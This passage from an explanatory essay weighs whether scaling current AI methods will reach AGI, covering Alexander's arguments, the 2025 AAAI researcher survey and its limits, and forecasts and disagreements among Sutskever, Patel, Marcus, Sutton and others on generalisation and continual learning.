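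Alexander answers the objection that the easiest discoveries come first by saying that the number of researchers has grown quickly and that AI will soon add to it. Another objection is that a new idea takes years to put into use, as the transformer did before ChatGPT. Alexander thinks companies spent most of those years building up to large scale, and they now have the chips. Sutskever's account of the field's history partly supports this. No experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips, so researchers can test a new idea cheaply and a large company can then scale it up. The delay could be longer for a system that has to learn by acting in the physical world, because more chips don't make physical events happen faster.

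The essay's other argument, which does not depend on Lindy's law, is that new paradigms have tended to arrive when an old one stopped turning computation into results, and progress then continued from that point. Alexander therefore recommends extrapolating from current progress even if language models will not reach AGI. The arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, just as reports of trouble with pretraining appeared, fits this pattern. But the pattern has few examples, and AI research also went through long periods when an approach stalled and no successor was ready.

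### What researchers and forecasters expect

The most quoted survey appears in a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's panel on the future of the field. In it, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. TechSpot describes the question as one about adding computing power and data to current models, which assumes the methods stay fixed. But the survey's phrase "current AI approaches" could also include reinforcement learning and written reasoning, so respondents may have had different experiments in mind.

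According to AAAI (2025), the survey had 475 respondents, 67% of them mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students. The association surveyed its own community, which includes many people who work on methods other than neural networks, and respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. The 76% is therefore probably not a share of all 475 respondents, and it certainly does not represent the staff of the leading laboratories.

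About 62% of the people who chose the topic of reasoning estimated that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. That is close to Marcus's position but hard to reconcile with what language models have done since. The Decoder lists other weaknesses that the panel identified, including long-term planning, continual learning and memory for past events. Two of these three are still among the clearest gaps. The survey took place before most of the results that now matter, so a repeat with separate questions about larger models, more reinforcement learning and new architectures would be much more informative.

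In 2023, Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would produce AGI by 2040. Patel gave a 30% chance that the sceptics were right, and thought AGI would take much longer in that case.

The leading critics expect a shorter delay. Sutskever told Patel that a system that can learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, or between 2030 and 2045. Javed told Sequoia Capital that Oak Lab's goal, a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, could be possible in five to ten years. Their estimates overlap with Patel's, which supports Alexander's conclusion better than Lindy's law does. But both are founders describing their own plans, and founders tend to be optimistic.

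### Disagreements about facts and about words

Part of the dispute is over what counts as scaling. When Patel asked what companies should scale next, Sutskever said that if someone finds a new way to train models, it becomes unclear whether they are scaling or just using their resources well. Sutskever, LeCun and Sutton all want to train large neural networks with a lot of computation, but they deny that today's method is enough. Patel's 70% explicitly includes better algorithms, so he could be right about 2040 even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that scaling alone has virtually no chance.

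Marcus cites Sutton's doubts as support, but the two disagree substantially about what researchers should build into machines. Marcus wants researchers to study how people reason and build some of that structure into machines. Sutton calls this the mistake that researchers keep repeating, and wants them to build in only the ability to discover such structure. On this question Sutton is closer to the laboratories than to Marcus.

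The disagreement over generalisation is also factual. Each new field will need its own training tasks if Sutskever is right that skill in one carries over poorly to the next, whereas Gwern's view implies that training on enough different tasks will eventually make a model good at tasks in general. Researchers could test this by leaving an entire field out of reinforcement learning and measuring whether performance in it improves as they add other fields.

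The two sides also disagree on whether a model must change its parameters to learn a job. Sutton and Javed think it must. Supporters of current methods hope that saved notes and very long inputs will be enough. These partly work in ARC-AGI-3, where a game lasts a few hundred moves, but a job lasts for years.
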